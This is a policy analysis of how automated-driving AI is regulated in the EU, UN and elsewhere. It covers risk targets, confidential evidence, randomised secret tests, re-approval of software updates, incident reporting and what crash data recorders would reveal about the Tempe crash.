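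Papers from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), suggest that there are still no specific requirements for AI. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, because their decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace after a crash. The Netherlands proposed an audited AI management system covering training data, model development and changes. For now, manufacturers have to address robustness and explainability in the safety case. For example, if the operational design domain includes rain, they have to argue that perception works in rain, but they choose the metric.

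The United Kingdom also found drafting problems in Regulation No. 185, where some requirements have no provision for assessing them and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. Amendments are planned, with final drafts due by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA (2026) welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

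### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to cars, but the Commission must take them into account when it adopts later acts on AI safety components under vehicle law. A carmaker will therefore have to look to vehicle regulations to find out how robust its pedestrian detector must be.

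The March 2026 amendment on valet parking was adopted under one of these vehicle laws. Its recitals cite advances in technology and alignment with UN rules but don't mention the AI Act. The duty to take the Act into account was due to apply only from August 2026, so later amendments will be a better test of how much difference that duty makes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus to delay the high-risk requirements. This matters less for cars than for products that the Act regulates directly.

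The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The second half of the definition is very broad. A pedestrian detector clearly qualifies, but a sign assistant that only displays speed limits is a harder case. A narrow reading would exclude it because the driver controls the speed, while a broad reading would include it because a driver who trusts a wrongly displayed "100" may speed through a village.

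The most sensible way to classify an AI component's risk is by what the rest of the car does with its output. ZF and BSI's audit team reasoned this way when it chose a risk level for its sign assistant. The classification would then have to change whenever a software update gives an existing component a new function.

### No agreed pass mark

The European Commission suggests an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can justify it. By the 3/$n$ rule, direct evidence that a vehicle meets this target would require about 30 million hours of operation without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to log those hours, so no authority can have such evidence before the first sale.

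The draft UN rules required an automated driving system (ADS) to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that nobody can yet measure this standard. It would prefer the absence of unreasonable risk as the interim standard, though that is no easier to measure, with objective metrics for individual scenarios to follow.

In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human-driver standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), they could compare the ADS with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour in other ways. The explanations would show what each manufacturer chose, but two could still choose reference drivers with different reaction times.

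The best available approach combines exact limits for simple situations with a target for overall risk. The EU regulation does this by requiring validation targets both overall and for each safety-relevant scenario. Suppose human drivers would cause eight deaths on motorways and two among pedestrians at night, while an ADS would cause four of each over the same distance. Total deaths would fall from ten to eight, but the risk to pedestrians would double, which only the scenario target would reveal.

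Regulators could also set exact limits for more situations, starting with those where physics mostly determines the answer, as it does for cut-ins. They could leave judgements about courtesy or traffic flow to the safety case.

### Access to proprietary models

The EU regulation divides the evidence into three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval, and the authority keeps a fuller package. The manufacturer keeps the confidential analyses but must make them available for inspection, for example at its own offices. It must keep them for ten years after production ends.

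This protects trade secrets and still lets the authority see the hazard analysis. But the regulation doesn't explicitly give the authority access to the network's parameters or the right to run its own attacks on the network, both of which the JRC's proposed white-box audit would require. The inspector may therefore see the manufacturer's robustness results without being able to repeat the tests.

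US manufacturers worry about disclosing too much. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants regulators to request only what they need and to sign confidentiality agreements. It also fears that what regulators learn from one company's system could influence how they assess a competitor's, and that safety documents could be used against manufacturers in US lawsuits. It doubts that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the UN text envisions.

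On-site testing would meet many of these objections. Inspectors could bring their test images and attack software to the manufacturer's premises, run them on the production model and leave with only the results. The manufacturer would have to prove that the tested model is the one in the cars, for instance with a cryptographic fingerprint of the software. Neutral third parties, which the TÜV association favours, could also run the tests, since a small national authority could hardly maintain expertise in every kind of driving model.

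The Alliance's doubts about capacity are more convincing, because EU assessors aren't required to have training in machine learning. These doubts are a reason to train assessors, but they don't show that manufacturers should assess themselves.

### Published and secret tests

Manufacturers can tune their systems to published tests, but they can't plan for secret ones. The EU regulation compromises by publishing the types of scenario and a minimum list of tests, while letting the authority choose the combinations of speed, target, road curvature and other values. The authority can also add scenarios from within the operational design domain (ODD).

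For example, a crossing-pedestrian test could allow 41 car speeds, 9 walking speeds, 10 starting positions and 10 outfits, or 36,900 combinations. If a developer tuned the car to 100 of them, a randomly chosen test would match one of them about once in 370 tests. The developer would do better to build a detector that works across the whole range.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation criticises the UN text for not defining the authority's confirmatory tests precisely, and proposes auditing the manufacturer's own tests instead. Safety campaigners want more physical tests. In comments on draft approval rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) says an audit alone is not enough to check compliance with another country's traffic rules. It wants tests on that country's roads, including whether the vehicle detects that it has crossed a border. ETSC has the stronger case here, given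 how much the performance of some planners deteriorated between Boston and Singapore.

A fair procedure would publish the ranges in advance, draw the values at random on the day of the test and disclose them afterwards. The EU regulation already requires test reports that are detailed enough to repeat the test, so a manufacturer can investigate a failure. Random values don't help with anything that stays the same in every test, such as the shape of the dummy, so authorities need to vary that as well.

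### Software updates after approval

Vehicles approved under the EU regulation must identify the software version relevant to the approval, and manufacturers must follow a UN regulation on software updates. These rules let an authority check which version a car is running, but not whether a retrained network still behaves like the approved one.

Suppose an update raises the share of pedestrians detected in fog from 94 to 98 per cent but lowers the share of cyclists detected at dusk from 99 to 97 per cent. Testing only pedestrian detection in fog would miss the decline in cyclist detection, so the manufacturer also has to repeat tests of functions it didn't mean to change.

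GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that OICA's representative agreed in 2022 that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval. Draft UN guidance from 2023 likewise recommended that updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. Under the Dutch proposal of October 2026, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, auditing the manufacturer's AI processes would instead avoid the need to approve model updates again.

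Requiring full re-approval for every update could delay urgent safety fixes, but auditing only the manufacturer's process could let a bad model through. A workable compromise would set limits in advance and let the manufacturer release an update under its own audited process if the ODD stayed the same and performance in any important group of scenarios did not fall by more than an agreed margin. Other updates would go to the authority. To prevent manufacturers from tuning models to the tests, the authority would keep some test data secret and replace it regularly, and the statistical plan would have to account for repeated attempts.

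### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A supplier may want to sell the same ADS to several carmakers. In October 2026 the UK and its vehicle approval agency examined whether authorities could approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, as they already do with tyres and lamps. They thought this could avoid repeated assessments, but saw difficulties in dividing the requirements, getting information from suppliers and deciding who is legally responsible.

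An ADS depends far more than a lamp does on the car it is installed in. If a camera is mounted one degree off, objects 50 metres away appear about 0.9 metres to one side unless the software corrects for it. The system could then place a cyclist in the wrong lane. Assumptions that held in the first vehicle may also fail in one with different brakes, tyres or windscreen.

The EU regulation requires details of how sensors are installed, including critical tolerances such as mounting angles, and further assessment if these details change. The UK paper suggests a flexible approach that combines shared safety-management requirements with validation in vehicles. This seems best because the authority could reuse evidence about the automated driving system but would still test how it works with each vehicle's sensors, brakes and steering.

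This division needs clear assumptions at each boundary. The ADS supplier might state that its planner is safe if the brakes reach a deceleration of 6 m/s² within 0.3 seconds, and the carmaker would then have to prove that they do. Authorities can check this boundary even if the ADS is an end-to-end model.

### In-service monitoring

Approval can't cover every situation, so regulators also rely on evidence from cars in use. EU manufacturers must collect and analyse data on safety-relevant incidents and report relevant occurrences to the authorities and the Commission. The UN rules also include monitoring and reporting. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew its incident reporting for ADS and Level 2 systems but reduce the requirements.

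Manufacturers and regulators disagree over what is worth reporting. The Alliance objects to the draft UN threshold of "medical attention" because it might include someone who gets a plaster from a pharmacy. It also argues that a minor bump can disable a sensor and require a tow truck. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing system. Common thresholds would save work and make countries' figures easier to compare, but if they are too high, investigators lose early warnings.

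Near misses could supply more of these warnings. A European Commission presentation to the UN group reported tests of possible indicators on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The dataset, SHRP2, comes from human drivers, so authorities would need to check whether the same indicators warn of an ADS's mistakes. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian may also fail to record the near miss.

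### Can the recorders explain a crash?

An event data recorder (EDR) stores the vehicle's motion and controls around a crash, such as speed and braking. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the ADS was active and what major actions it took. The EU regulation requires a similar record of 17 kinds of occurrence, including activation, failures, emergency manoeuvres and collisions, though it doesn't use the term DSSAD.

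The Tempe crash shows what these records would and would not reveal.

| Question about the crash | EDR | ADS record under the EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going? | Yes | Not required |
| Was the ADS driving? | Not by itself | Yes |
| When did an emergency manoeuvre begin? | Indirectly, from braking | Yes |
| Which software version was running? | Not by itself | Yes |
| How did the software classify the pedestrian? | No | Not required |
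| Where did it expect her to go? | No | Not required |

The last two rows contain the cause investigators found in the software. The regulation requires a reason for each occurrence "as appropriate", but the reason could be as short as "obstacle ahead". The ordinary timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, although some labels in Tempe changed within a tenth of a second.

An amendment to the UN rules proposed in May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require visual images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. That period would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, which began 5.6 seconds before impact. Images can show whether a pedestrian was visible, but not whether the software detected her or what it predicted she would do.

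Balcombe (2023), in *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, discusses this problem using an imagined crash in which a car hits Molly, a girl crossing the road alone. He distinguishes the car's intended behaviour, which tests and simulation support before approval, from its actual behaviour, which needs evidence from the road. If nobody witnesses the crash, that evidence may have to come from the car itself.

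For a modular system, the recorder should therefore also keep the detected objects, their labels and forecasts, and the chosen path for the seconds around a crash. An end-to-end model may not produce all of these. Investigators would instead need the complete sensor data, the exact software and any internal memory carried over from earlier frames to rerun the model. They could then remove the pedestrian from the scene or change her position and see whether the car makes the same mistake. The mandatory images and software version would help, but a replay from images alone would leave out the radar, which in Tempe detected her first.
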